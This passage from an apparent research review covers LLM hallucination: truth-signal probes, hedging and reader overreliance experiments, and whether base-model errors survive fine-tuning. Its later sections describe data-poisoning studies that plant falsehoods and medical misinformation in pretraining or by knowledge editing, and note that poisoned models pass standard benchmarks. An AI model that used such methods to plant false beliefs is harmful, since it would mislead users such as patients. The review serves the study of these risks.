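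The 52% probably overstates the share of right answers that leading models would lose. In Kalai and colleagues' experiment, the two-answer check removed about two-thirds of GPT-5's wrong answers and only a seventh of its right ones. The results aren't directly comparable, because the simulation had a stricter target of removing four-fifths of wrong answers. But the experiment does suggest that a simple check can remove many errors while losing few right answers, even if removing nearly all errors would still mean losing many.

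Yona and colleagues conjecture that the limit is fundamental, because a model can't report an error that it doesn't represent as one. They point out that developers have trained models to admit to deliberate rule-breaking, but the admissions didn't extend to hallucinations. This evidence is suggestive at best, since other things could also explain it, for example training data with too few admitted hallucinations.

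Yona and colleagues propose keeping the doubtful answers and hedging them. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 60% confidence, and that confidence is calibrated. Abstaining on all of them avoids 40 errors but loses 60 correct answers. Hedging all of them keeps the correct answers and warns the reader about the errors, but the reader still has to find out which are which. Yona and colleagues define a hallucination as a *confident* error, so a hedged error no longer counts as one. The redefinition doesn't make the answers more accurate, and its value depends on readers responding to the hedge.

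Their practical point holds under whichever definition is used. To hedge faithfully, a model only needs to detect its own confidence, say 0.6, and choose words that match it. It doesn't need to find out whether the answer is true, which makes the problem easier because the model already contains everything it needs.

### The case for a hidden truth signal

Other researchers think that models contain more information about truth than these AUROC values imply, and that better probes will extract it. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence, from tests of three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Each model generated 1,000 answers per question, and the researchers added the correct answer if it was missing.

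They then measured how often each scoring method ranked a correct answer above a wrong one:

K = (pairs with the correct answer ranked higher) / (all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer)

A probe of the activations ranked answers better than either word probabilities or asking the model whether an answer was true. Its advantage in K over the best of these other methods averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

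One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name "B58" with a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" about 0.01. It never generated "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, but the probe ranked that answer first. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked a correct answer that the model had never generated above every wrong one.

The models generated no correct answer for 56% of the questions, and the 9% is about one in six of those. For the rest, the probe did not rank the correct answer first even after the researchers had supplied it. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score from 1,000 attempts raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%.

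In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) found a similar gap within a single run of a model. They studied the first token of answers to PopQA questions in models with up to 14 billion parameters. In a substantial share of wrong answers, the correct token ranked above plausible alternatives, such as other birthplaces, in the middle layers, but a different token ranked first at the end. In most of the models, strengthening the correct token at the last layer made it the top choice in most failures. Most of the full answers were still wrong.

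Both studies show that models sometimes register the right answer internally when they give a wrong one. They are weaker evidence that this could be used to warn users, because the researchers already knew the correct answer and could look for it. A clinic's assistant would need a signal that works when the correct answer isn't known in advance.

A general truth signal would meet that need, and probes appear to find one on simple statements. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind and worked well on the other four. When the model had changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise, the probes did little better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55. A probe trained on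 all the kinds of data together worked on these cases too. Ying and colleagues conclude that general truth directions exist and that earlier probes had failed to find them.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) are more sceptical in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, a probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. But in layers 4 to 10, the same probe classified negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", almost exactly backwards, because it had learned something about the form of the sentences. This problem disappeared in the middle layers. Probes also did worse on statements that required several steps of counting or arithmetic.

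Most of these statements concern facts that the models have probably learned correctly. Success on them therefore shows that activations differ when a sentence conflicts with what a model has learned, but not that they differ when the model has learned something false. In a related objection, Yona and colleagues say that better probes would need a truth signal that covers the whole range of rare facts, and they doubt that one exists.

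### Errors held firmly and errors held in doubt

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) sorted models' wrong answers by how much they depended on the name of the prompt's subject. They gave 12,293 prompts, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of", to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They then blocked the flow of information from the name and measured how much each model's predictions changed. They classed a wrong answer as an *associated* hallucination if it depended on the name more than correct answers did on average. "Chicago" would be one, since Obama's name and the city often occur together. They called the remaining wrong answers *unassociated*.

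For Llama, detection methods separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, but the range for associated errors was only 0.48 to 0.69, the low end of which is no better than chance. Training taught Llama to decline 82% of the unassociated errors but only 33% of the associated ones.

Cheang and colleagues conclude that the activations mainly show whether a model is recalling something it has learned, true or not. This would explain why studies of truth signals disagree. A probe can look excellent if most errors in its test set are guesses about obscure people, and poor if most are false associations with famous ones.

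Associated errors made up 16% of Llama's wrong answers overall, but the share rose from about 1% for the least popular subjects to nearly 30% for the most popular. People presumably ask more about popular subjects, so the overall figure may understate how often users meet such errors. The line between associated and other errors is somewhat arbitrary, however, and it is based on reliance on a name rather than agreement among repeated answers, so a model doesn't necessarily give an associated error every time.

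*Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how well models monitor themselves, also cites work that found high-certainty errors consistently across models and tasks. It describes a divided field, with some studies finding signs of self-monitoring and others concluding that models' confidence judgements are still far from effective.

Whether the clinic could detect an inherited error about the two drugs depends on which kind of error the foundation model had. A faithful assistant would hedge the error only if its own answers varied. If it says "safe" every time, improving its hedging would not help, and a probe might not help either if the activations resemble those for a correct answer.

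Fine-tuning could also remove a model's uncertainty about an error. Suppose six out of ten of the foundation model's answers call the drugs safe together and four warn against combining them, which gives a semantic entropy of 0.67. After fine-tuning, all ten of the assistant's answers might call the combination safe, with an entropy of 0. A test that recorded only each model's most common answer would find the same error in both but miss this change. To detect it, an investigator has to ask both models the question repeatedly and compare how often each model's answers disagree with one another.

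## Experiments on how readers take unhedged answers

Missing hedges do little harm if readers check plain statements. If the nurse looked up every answer that didn't begin with "I'm certain", she would find the warning about the two drugs even if the assistant's reply had no hedge. Researchers have tested how people respond when an AI system states an answer plainly.

### A trivia game with an imaginary assistant

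Zhou and colleagues had people play a game with an imaginary AI agent called Marvin. The questions asked for obscure capitals, such as Palau's, chosen so that few participants would know them. In the first version, 25 people each saw 106 questions with only the opening of Marvin's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose either to rely on Marvin or to look up the answer later. They relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time when the opening expressed certainty, and just as often when it was a plain one such as "The answer is...". When the opening contained a hedge, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

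This is direct evidence that people treat a plain statement as a confident one, but the design probably exaggerates the effect of wording. Participants had no answer to judge and knew little about the subject, so they had to rely almost entirely on the wording. By contrast, a nurse reading a full reply about two drugs can compare it with what she learned in training.

Three new groups of 25 then played 50 rounds in which they saw Marvin's full answers and got feedback. Players gained 1 point for relying on a correct answer, lost 1 point for relying on a wrong one, and scored 0 for looking the answer up. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, so a player who always relied on them would finish with 0, the same as a player who always looked the answer up.

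In one group, Marvin always used strengtheners for correct answers and hedges for wrong ones, and participants made the right choice 97% of the time. In the other two groups, Marvin misused these markers in the first 20 rounds. The overconfident Marvin used strengtheners for five wrong answers, and the underconfident one hedged five correct answers. In the last 30 rounds, the markers were accurate, and participants made the right choice 98% of the time after the underconfident start but only 86% after the overconfident one.

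Zhou and colleagues also say that people relied too much on the overconfident Marvin in the early rounds, when they accepted 81% of strengthened answers although only 66% were correct. Under the game's scoring, however, accepting an answer with a two-in-three chance of being correct gains a third of a point on average, so it made sense for anyone who didn't know the capitals to accept these answers.

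The later drop to 86% is better evidence of harm, although most of it probably came from distrust of correct answers. Participants in this group relied on 9% of hedged answers. If that rate held in the last 30 rounds, relying on hedged answers explains only about a third of their mistakes, and the rest came from needlessly looking up correct answers. The 12-point gap is a rough estimate because the groups were small. The researchers excluded the worst-performing 20% of participants to remove careless ones, which may also have removed people who found the markers confusing.

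### Medical questions with a search engine

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, ran a more realistic experiment with 404 people in the United States. Participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, adapted from real replies by Microsoft's Copilot. One of these groups saw only unhedged answers. In the other two, a random half of the answers began with a hedge, worded in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and impersonally for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems like..."). Four of the engine's eight answers were wrong.

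| Group | Agreed with the AI | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers only | 81% | 64% | 89% | 33% |
| Half with first-person hedges | 75% | 73% | 90% | 48% |
| Half with impersonal hedges | 78% | 68% | 89% | 40% |
| No AI | 58% | 74% | 78% | 65% |

Access to the AI made people search much less on their own. Those who saw only plain answers reported doing their own internet search for 19% of questions, compared with 93% for people without the AI. When the AI was wrong, the plain-answer group gave its wrong answer 67% of the time. The answers included links, but participants seem to have overstated how much they used them. They reported reading the linked sources for 64% to 72% of questions, depending on the group, but clicked on a link for only 31% to 35%.

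First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy, while impersonal hedges had smaller effects that weren't significant. But the two hedged groups didn't differ significantly on either measure, so this is weak evidence that "I'm not sure" works better than "It's not clear". Comparing answers within each group suggests the opposite. In the impersonal group, agreement fell significantly, from 85% for plain answers to 71% for hedged ones, but in the first-person group it fell only from 80% to 73%.

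First-person hedges may have made people warier of the whole system, including its unhedged answers. When the system gave a wrong answer without a hedge, people in the first-person group answered correctly 44% of the time, compared with 33% in each of the other two AI groups. They were also less willing to use the system in future. The accuracy comparison is exploratory, but it suggests an occasional hedge can change how people read the unhedged statements around it.

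Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong. General caution still improved accuracy because half of the engine's answers were wrong. With a more accurate system, equally cautious people would catch fewer errors and do more needless checking. The engine's high error rate also helps explain why people without the engine did best.

Other ways of showing uncertainty can backfire. In a large experiment, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared uncertainty cues attached to individual words, to relations within an answer and to the whole answer. Word-level cues made people agree with the AI more often without helping them detect errors. Relation-level cues led people to click fewer links and search the web less. People may have relied on these cues instead of checking, which would help only if the cues were accurate.

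### What readers can tell from an explanation

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested whether the explanations chatbots usually give with their answers reveal how reliable those answers are. In the study, 301 people in the United States read real answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, then estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

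The models' own probabilities separated correct answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. Participants' estimates scored only 0.59 to 0.60, so much of the information about which answers to doubt never reached the reader. People who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly weren't significantly better at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

Participants also overestimated how often the models were right, but the choice of questions may have enlarged this error. The researchers chose questions spread fairly evenly from low to high model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. People who expected an ordinary mix of questions would have guessed too high. This problem affects the AUROC gap less, because AUROC depends on how people ranked the answers and not on their average estimate.

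In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied in length. People were more confident in an answer when its wording was more certain. Their confidence also rose with length, from a single sentence to a short explanation (about 24 to 34 words) to a long one (about 64 to 115 words). But the extra text didn't help them tell correct answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the single sentence. A detailed but mistaken explanation from the clinic's assistant could therefore make the nurse more confident in the answer without making the error easier to spot.

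Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They kept only the ratings in which the two happened to match, such as those for low-confidence answers with low-confidence wording. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating correct answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation using existing ratings, so participants had no chance to learn that the wording was reliable. Zhou and colleagues' players did have that chance, and they learned to use accurate markers almost perfectly within about 20 rounds.

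Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved participants' estimates but not their own answers to the multiple-choice questions. They could tell which of the model's answers to doubt but didn't know enough to correct them. Accuracy did rise in Kim and colleagues' study, where participants could search the web. A hedge thus seems most useful to someone who can consult another source, such as a nurse with a drug reference.

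### Whether "very likely" means the same to people and models

A hedge could still mislead if people and models understood it differently. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models what probability each of 11 expressions conveys and compared the replies with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and gave similar, though usually slightly higher, probabilities. The largest gap was for "possible", at about 51% for the models and 37% for people.

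A model that correctly interprets a phrase such as "very likely" may still use it inaccurately. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared people's ratings of such phrases with values fitted to GPT-4o's results on SciQ, a set of science questions. They chose the values that made each phrase best predict whether an answer was correct.

| Phrase | Value from people's ratings | Value fitted to GPT-4o's answers |
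|---|---|---|
| "confident" | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| "I think" | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| "almost certain" | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| "very likely" | 0.85 | 0.36 |

Duan and colleagues take the differences to mean that models and people give the phrases different meanings. But the fitted values reflect how often GPT-4o was right when it used a phrase, not how it would define the phrase. Some values probably also come from very few answers, since "can", "reasonable to assume" and "very likely" all have exactly the same fitted value and "likely" has a value of zero. The safest conclusion is that readers can't assume that answers an AI calls "almost certain" are right as often as the phrase implies, even if the model would define the phrase as they do.

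### Differences among situations and languages

How people respond to a phrase also depends on the context. In *REL-A.I.*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) adapted the Marvin game for three experiments, each with 50 people in the United States. Participants relied on "I'm pretty sure it's..." 20% more often when it came from an agent that usually hedged than from one that usually sounded certain. Adding "I'm happy to help!" also increased reliance. Reliance varied by subject too, with people accepting strengthened answers 90% of the time in mathematics and 83% in law.

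The effects are plausible, but the reported significance tests make them look far more certain than they are. The researchers resampled their data 1,000 times for each condition and then apparently treated the resamples as separate observations. More resampling would make almost any difference look significant, even with no new participants. The experiments also hid the answers from participants, as the first version of the Marvin game did, so context may matter less when people can see an answer and assess it.

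Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited 45 bilingual people each for French, German and Japanese. Each participant played a similar trivia game in English and the other language, so the comparison between languages doesn't depend on some people being more trusting than others. Participants relied on strengthened answers 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. The English rate is well below the figure of about 90% in the first Marvin experiment, which shows how much these rates depend on the participants and phrases.

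Extra hedges may not protect Japanese readers from relying too much on AI answers. When prompted to include an epistemic marker, GPT-4o used a hedge in 59% of its Japanese answers, far more often than in English. But participants were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English, perhaps because hedging is so common in Japanese that it signals less doubt.

Rathi and colleagues multiplied the rate at which people relied on strengthened answers by the share of GPT-4o's strengthened answers that were wrong, which gave 7.5% for English and 11.7% for Japanese. These figures estimate how often a reader would accept a wrong answer when GPT-4o uses a strengthener. They don't account for how often it uses one, so they can't show which language's readers accept more errors overall.

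This seems to conflict with the low probabilities that the few Japanese raters in Terranova and colleagues' study gave to high-certainty phrases. But assigning a probability is a different task from deciding whether to look something up. Someone might read "certainly" as 80% and still rely on it.

### Replies in real conversations

All of these experiments used set questions, and participants had little at stake. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, instead studied 489,283 pairs of AI answers and user replies from two collections of real conversations. They used a language model to classify the replies. In about 369,000 pairs, the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation, and in 29% of those, the user asked for support or disputed the answer.

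Users were generally more likely both to question and to dispute an answer if it expressed uncertainty. Hedges were linked slightly more strongly to questions such as "Are you sure?" than to disagreement, especially in technical help. This fits the experiments, but it doesn't show that the hedges caused the questions. Models may hedge more on hard problems, where users would question the answers anyway.

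Many answers also sounded better supported than they were. About 32% referred to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address.

Biswas and Lin couldn't tell how many people checked an answer elsewhere, because they saw only what users typed next and left out answers that received no reply. Their figures would omit a nurse who doubted the assistant and closed the chat to consult a drug reference, and also one who believed it and gave the patient both drugs.

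## Experiments on whether a base model's errors survive fine-tuning

In the invented clinic case, the wrong answer the nurse received came from the foundation model, because nothing in the software firm's data mentioned the two drugs together. Real errors can pass into a task model this way only if fine-tuning does not remove them. Here, "base model" means whichever model the researchers fine-tune.

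### Why fine-tuning leaves many facts alone

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights in many small steps. At each step, the developer runs some task examples through the model, measures the loss L (a number that is higher the worse the model predicted them), and adjusts the weights to lower it. In the simplest method:

change in weights = −η × ∇L

Here η (eta) sets the size of the step, and ∇L, the gradient, lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. Let s be the log-probability of a false answer, such as "Yes, she can take both." One step changes it by roughly:

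change in s ≈ −η × (∇s · ∇L)

The dot product ∇s · ∇L is positive if the weight changes that make the false answer more likely also raise the loss. It is close to zero if those changes have little effect on the loss. If the clinic's guidelines warn against combining the drugs, the dot product is positive and training makes the false answer less likely. If the guidelines never mention the pair, the loss doesn't depend on the model's answer about it, and any change in that answer is a side effect of training on something else.

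Fine-tuning does have side effects, because each weight helps produce many answers. Training on guidelines about other blood thinners could change the answer about this one, and so could training on many example replies that begin with "Yes".

In *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Google's PaLM 8B on general instructions and inserted absurd claims into the data, such as that mammals came to Earth from Uranus. They compared the weight changes from learning a claim with those from the instructions, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was 0.003, compared with 0.88 between the weight changes from two successive rounds of training on the same claim.

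The instructions therefore did little to strengthen or weaken the claims directly. After training on a claim as few as 10 times, the model quickly forgot much of it but could still produce some of its key words 10,000 steps later.

A cosine near 0 is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost any two unrelated changes to billions of weights will have a cosine near 0. The choice of claims also matters, because ordinary statements containing the same key words faded faster than the absurd ones, and a plausible mistake about two drugs may behave more like an ordinary statement.

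### What a low-rank adapter can change

Low-rank adapters might seem to make survival almost certain, because they leave all the original weights frozen. In a model with about 7 billion parameters, a typical weight matrix W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. A rank-8 adapter adds the product of two much thinner matrices to it:

W′ = W + BA

- W has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights, all frozen.
- B has 4,096 × 8 = 32,768 weights, and A has 8 × 4,096 = 32,768.
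- The developer therefore trains 65,536 weights, or 0.39% as many as W contains.

The product BA is itself a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so training this small share of numbers can change every entry of W, and it doesn't follow that 99.61% of the model's facts are safe. The rank limits the variety of the changes, because A reduces each input to eight numbers, which B turns into an adjustment to the output. Any question that produces large values for these eight numbers gets a noticeably different output from this part of the model, even if the question has nothing to do with the fine-tuning task.

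The frozen weights still contain the old claim, and removing the adapter would bring back the old answer. But the nurse gets the output of the weights and the adapter together, and only a test can show whether that output still contains the error.

### An invented count of inherited errors

Suppose a field consists of 1,000 facts and the base model gets 120 of them wrong. The fine-tuning data correctly state 200 of the facts, including 24 that the base model gets wrong. If fine-tuning corrects all 24 and changes nothing else, the fine-tuned model still has 96 inherited errors.

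The error rate over the whole field falls only from 12% to 9.6%. If the developer draws test questions from the same 200 facts, however, the errors fall from 24 to 0 and the task model appears perfect. It is still wrong on 96 of the other 800 facts, or 12%, the same rate as before.

The task data cover a fifth of the facts and, as expected by chance, a fifth of the errors. A developer who tested the base model first could write statements that target its mistakes, and 120 of these might correct more errors than 200 arbitrary ones.

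The example assumes that one correct statement is enough to fix an error, and that training doesn't change the model's answers about the other 800 facts. In fact, training could fix some of the 96 errors or make some correct answers wrong.

### Two base models that differ in one falsehood

A base model and its task model could also share a wrong answer because the task data contain the same mistake, or because many models get the question wrong for similar reasons.

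A controlled experiment would settle the matter. Researchers would train two base models in the same way on the same data, except that one set of data contained a planted falsehood. They would fine-tune both on identical task data and ask each model the question many times, before and after. Let f₀ and f₁ be the shares of answers that repeat the falsehood in the planted model before and after fine-tuning, and c₀ and c₁ the same shares in the clean model. Then:

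survival rate = (f₁ − c₁) / (f₀ − c₀)

Suppose the planted model gives the false answer 90% of the time before fine-tuning and 70% after, while the clean model gives it 2% of the time before and 6% after. The gap between the two models shrinks from 88 percentage points to 64, so the survival rate is 64/88, or 73%. Without the clean model, the researchers would have attributed all of the 70% to the base model, including the part that the task data or chance would have produced anyway.

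Researchers would need to repeat this with many falsehoods and several training runs, since a single run can give an unusual result by chance. Pretraining large models twice is expensive, and the published experiments all fall short of this design in some respect. In most of them, researchers introduce the falsehood after pretraining, which is much cheaper.

### Falsehoods planted in pretraining

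Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, pretrained models with between 604 million and 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of text. In the experiment on beliefs, 0.1% of the text consisted of invented chats that always favoured one side of a comparison. Fifty of the comparisons were factual, and in these the chats gave the wrong answer, for example that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest or that Europe is larger than Africa.

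The researchers then turned both the planted and the clean models into assistants, using the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and tested them on held-out questions. At every model size, they report a consistent bias towards the answers planted in pretraining, compared with the clean models. When asked whether Texas is larger than California, the 7-billion-parameter assistant said without hedging that Texas is slightly smaller, and supported this with badly wrong areas for both states.

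This is strong evidence that fine-tuned models can inherit a base model's errors, because the two groups of assistants had different pretraining text but the same later training. However, Zhang and colleagues checked the pretrained models for bias only through examples, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the original bias post-training removed. The planted text made up 0.1% of the pretraining data, or 100 million tokens, with at least a million for each comparison. A mistaken forum post about two drugs would contribute far less. The later training also taught the models to chat, so it was unlikely to correct what they had learned about mountains.

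Much smaller amounts of false text can affect a model's medical answers. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the training tokens in The Pile, a popular collection of pretraining text, with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to make harmful medical errors. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, one version used about 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation, which made up a million of the 100 billion training tokens, and harmful content rose by 4.8%. TechSpot reports that the models also produced more harmful content on medical subjects that the planted articles didn't target.

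These results show that false text can give a pretrained model false beliefs. They don't measure how often those beliefs survive fine-tuning for a specific task. Alber and colleagues also found that the corrupted models scored as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks, so the software firm in the clinic case could have compared several foundation models on those benchmarks and still chosen one with planted errors.

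### Further training with and without the fact

In the invented count, whether an error survives depends only on whether the task data mention the fact. Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested this in *Misinformation Without Triggers*. They continued the training of Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small open model, on statements about capital cities. For 11 countries in each run, the data contained 1,000 statements naming a false capital, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and 465 naming the true one. They then trained copies of the resulting model for another 2,048 steps, one only on geography statements about other countries and another on true statements about those 11 countries.

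The false answers became more common after training on other countries. The model began 121 of 165 answers with the false capital before this training and 146 afterwards, and the number rose in each of the three runs. The extra training may have made the model more likely to reply with a city at all, which would explain the increase.

Training on the true statements had the opposite effect. In direct comparisons between the two capitals, the corrected models preferred the true one in 163 of 165 cases, while the models trained on other countries preferred it in 14 of 165. Both groups received the same amount of further training, so the difference came from the content of that training.

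Smaller tests on other models gave similar results, though each used a single run. After further training on text that left out the affected facts, Llama 3.1 8B still produced 11 of 12 planted falsehoods and Gemma 2 9B produced all 12. In two models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, about half of the direct answers were still false. Training on correct statements fixed all 12 sentences in both Llama and Gemma.

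These experiments resemble the clinic case more closely than Zhang and colleagues' do, because the later data stayed close to the subject without mentioning the fact. They still don't fully test fine-tuning for a task, since the later data were statements of fact and general text, not examples of a job such as answering patients' letters. The false statements also made up about 35% of the tokens in the training that planted them, so the models had learned them unusually thoroughly.

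Training on correct statements may also fix a model's answer without removing every effect of the false ones. After correction, the planted models preferred the true capital by a median log-probability margin of 4.5 to 5.1, compared with 12.9 to 16.8 for models that had never seen the false statements. Further training toward the false answer might therefore reverse the corrected answers more easily, although Tian and Rizoiu didn't test that.

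In another version of the experiment, false statements replaced all the true ones. Correction again fixed the direct answers, but the corrected models failed a game in which a fixed rule used their yes-or-no answers to pick the capital from eight cities. Their answers led to the correct city on 10.8% of boards, slightly below chance, compared with 88.4% for clean models given the same correction.

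Tian and Rizoiu take this as a sign that repairing a fact doesn't repair the decisions built on it. The result is less clearly about inherited beliefs, though, because learning a falsehood and then unlearning it had somehow damaged an ability, which is different from keeping the falsehood. Before correction, the planted models made 81% to 94% of their choices in the game correctly. Afterwards, they picked the planted city on only 25 of 825 boards, and their yes-or-no answers had become almost random.

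The amount of training may matter as well as its content. In *Layer of Truth* (2025), Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka planted falsehoods by continued pretraining and checked the models along the way. The models' preferences usually stayed the same for a long time, then switched quickly to the false answer. If training on true statements works the same way, an error could appear to survive a short round of fine-tuning when a little more would have removed it.

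### Edited facts

The largest set of measurements comes from research on *knowledge editing*, a group of methods that change a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a particular question. An edit can correct a mistake or introduce one. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) edited four open models, fine-tuned them on unrelated tasks and checked how many of the edits still worked. They tested 254 combinations of model, data, editing method, number of edits and fine-tuning method.

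The table shows results for 1,000 edits with two methods, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, followed by fine-tuning on common-sense questions. An edit counts as successful if the model ranks the planted answer first. The third column has two figures because the researchers used two kinds of low-rank adapter.

| Model and editing method | Success before fine-tuning | After adapters | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
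| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99% | 85%, 85% | 99% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99% | 85%, 82% | 99% |
| GPT2-XL, MEMIT | 78% | 44%, 45% | 81% |
| GPT2-XL, AlphaEdit | 93% | 55%, 55% | 25% |
| Llama 2 7B, AlphaEdit | 93% | 50%, 52% | 24% |

The table omits Llama 2 with MEMIT because the paper gives identical figures for it on two sets of questions, probably by mistake. For that combination, success with 100 edits fell from 86% to 76% and 72% with adapters, and to 23% with full fine-tuning.

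On average across the set-ups with these questions, full fine-tuning cut the success rate by 38% of its original value, and the two kinds of adapter cut it by 29% and 30%. The reductions varied widely. Full fine-tuning cut success by about 5% in GPT-J and by 74% in Llama 2.

Fine-tuning with adapters thus erased many facts that the task data never mentioned, even though it changed few weights. In GPT-J it erased more than full fine-tuning did. In another test, Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned only the layers of Llama 2 that the edits had not touched. The share of planted answers that the model still preferred to the original ones fell from 100% to 60%. A fact may not survive even if the weights that store it stay the same, because the other layers affect how the model uses the fact.

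The paper also reports that training only some of the layers erased more edits than training all of them. The size of this difference is uncertain because the paper's figures for training all layers conflict. It gives a success rate of 91% in one part and 49% to 57% in another for what seems to be the same combination.

In five of six comparisons, fewer edits survived fine-tuning on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, than fine-tuning on common-sense questions. This fits the idea that fine-tuning is more likely to change an answer when the task data cover similar material. However, there were only six comparisons, and some of the differences were small.

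When fine-tuning removed an edit, the model didn't always return to its original answer. In one case, the researchers changed a person's place of work from Paris to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model answered London. A base model's error could therefore turn into a different error in the task model, and anyone testing only for the original wording would wrongly conclude that it had been corrected.

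Tian and Rizoiu found a similar problem with Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action of some kind, and police had charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. Of 36 answers from models trained on the posts, 15 stated that police had arrested people for arson, but only seven of those gave the figure 183. The others gave figures such as 13 or 133. The experiment didn't include a separate fine-tuning stage, but it shows that searching for one exact wrong answer can miss most of the answers affected by an error.

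### From edits to ordinary errors

Many planted facts disappeared under unrelated training in Cheng and colleagues' experiment but became more common in Tian and Rizoiu's. The way each team planted them probably explains much of the difference. Cheng and colleagues used edits, which make a small change to a few layers, while Tian and Rizoiu trained their models on each falsehood about 3,000 times, in three passes through data that stated it 1,000 times. Cheng and colleagues also found that edits changed the models' activations much less than fine-tuning did, and that the edits that fine-tuning erased had changed them less than the edits that lasted.

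Ordinary pretraining errors probably fall somewhere between the edits and the false capitals in durability. A misconception that appears in many texts may be about as durable as the false capitals, while a mistake from one forum post might be as fragile as an edit, or more so. In the invented example, a 30% loss like the one adapters caused would leave about 67 of the 96 untouched errors, and the model could still answer some of the other 29 questions wrongly in a new way. If the errors were as durable as the false capitals, nearly all 96 would remain.

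None of these experiments measured how the assistants' wording changed. Zhang and colleagues compared the probabilities of two answers, and Cheng and colleagues looked at which answer ranked first. A model could have become much more or much less consistent about a falsehood without either result showing it.

### What research on social bias adds

Researchers have studied the inheritance of social bias for longer, with mixed results. In *When Does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) found that biases of a pretrained image classifier could persist after fine-tuning, even when they had removed the bias from the task data. The researchers had planted some of these biases, and others came from standard pretraining data.

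Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested language models on predicting people's occupations from online biographies and detecting toxic comments. Reducing the bias of the pretrained model before fine-tuning did little to make the finished classifiers fairer. Biases in the task data, more than biases in the pretrained model, explained the differences in how the classifiers treated groups. Pretraining still had some influence, since simple changes to the task data that should have reduced bias didn't work in pretrained models.

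The task data are probably important for facts too. Each of Steed and colleagues' tasks had many labelled examples involving the relevant groups, so fine-tuning had many chances to replace what the model had learned about them. The equivalent in the invented example is the 200 facts stated in the task data. For those facts, the task data should largely determine the outcome, and if they contained mistakes, the task model would learn those instead.

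The comparison does not hold for the other 800 facts. References to men and women appear in almost any collection of text, so nearly all fine-tuning tends to strengthen or weaken a gender bias at least slightly. But a claim about one pair of drugs may not appear in the fine-tuning data at all. Steed and colleagues' finding therefore gives little reason to expect that fine-tuning will remove errors on subjects the task data leave out.

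Bias and factual error also need different measurements. A bias is a tendency over many cases, such as a classifier recognising male surgeons more often than female ones, and it can shrink by half. The answer to a single factual question is usually right or wrong. If a false answer remains the most probable one, the user still sees it even after a large fall in its probability. A small fall can be enough to correct the output if a correct answer was almost as probable. Survival rates for bias therefore can't be used as survival rates for factual errors.

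Salman and colleagues' finding about balanced data resembles one by Tian and Rizoiu, in which true statements corrected the direct answers but left a smaller margin in favour of the correct ones. Both results suggest that good task data can leave some trace of earlier training. But image classifiers are very different from language models, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

### The case for "catastrophic inheritance"

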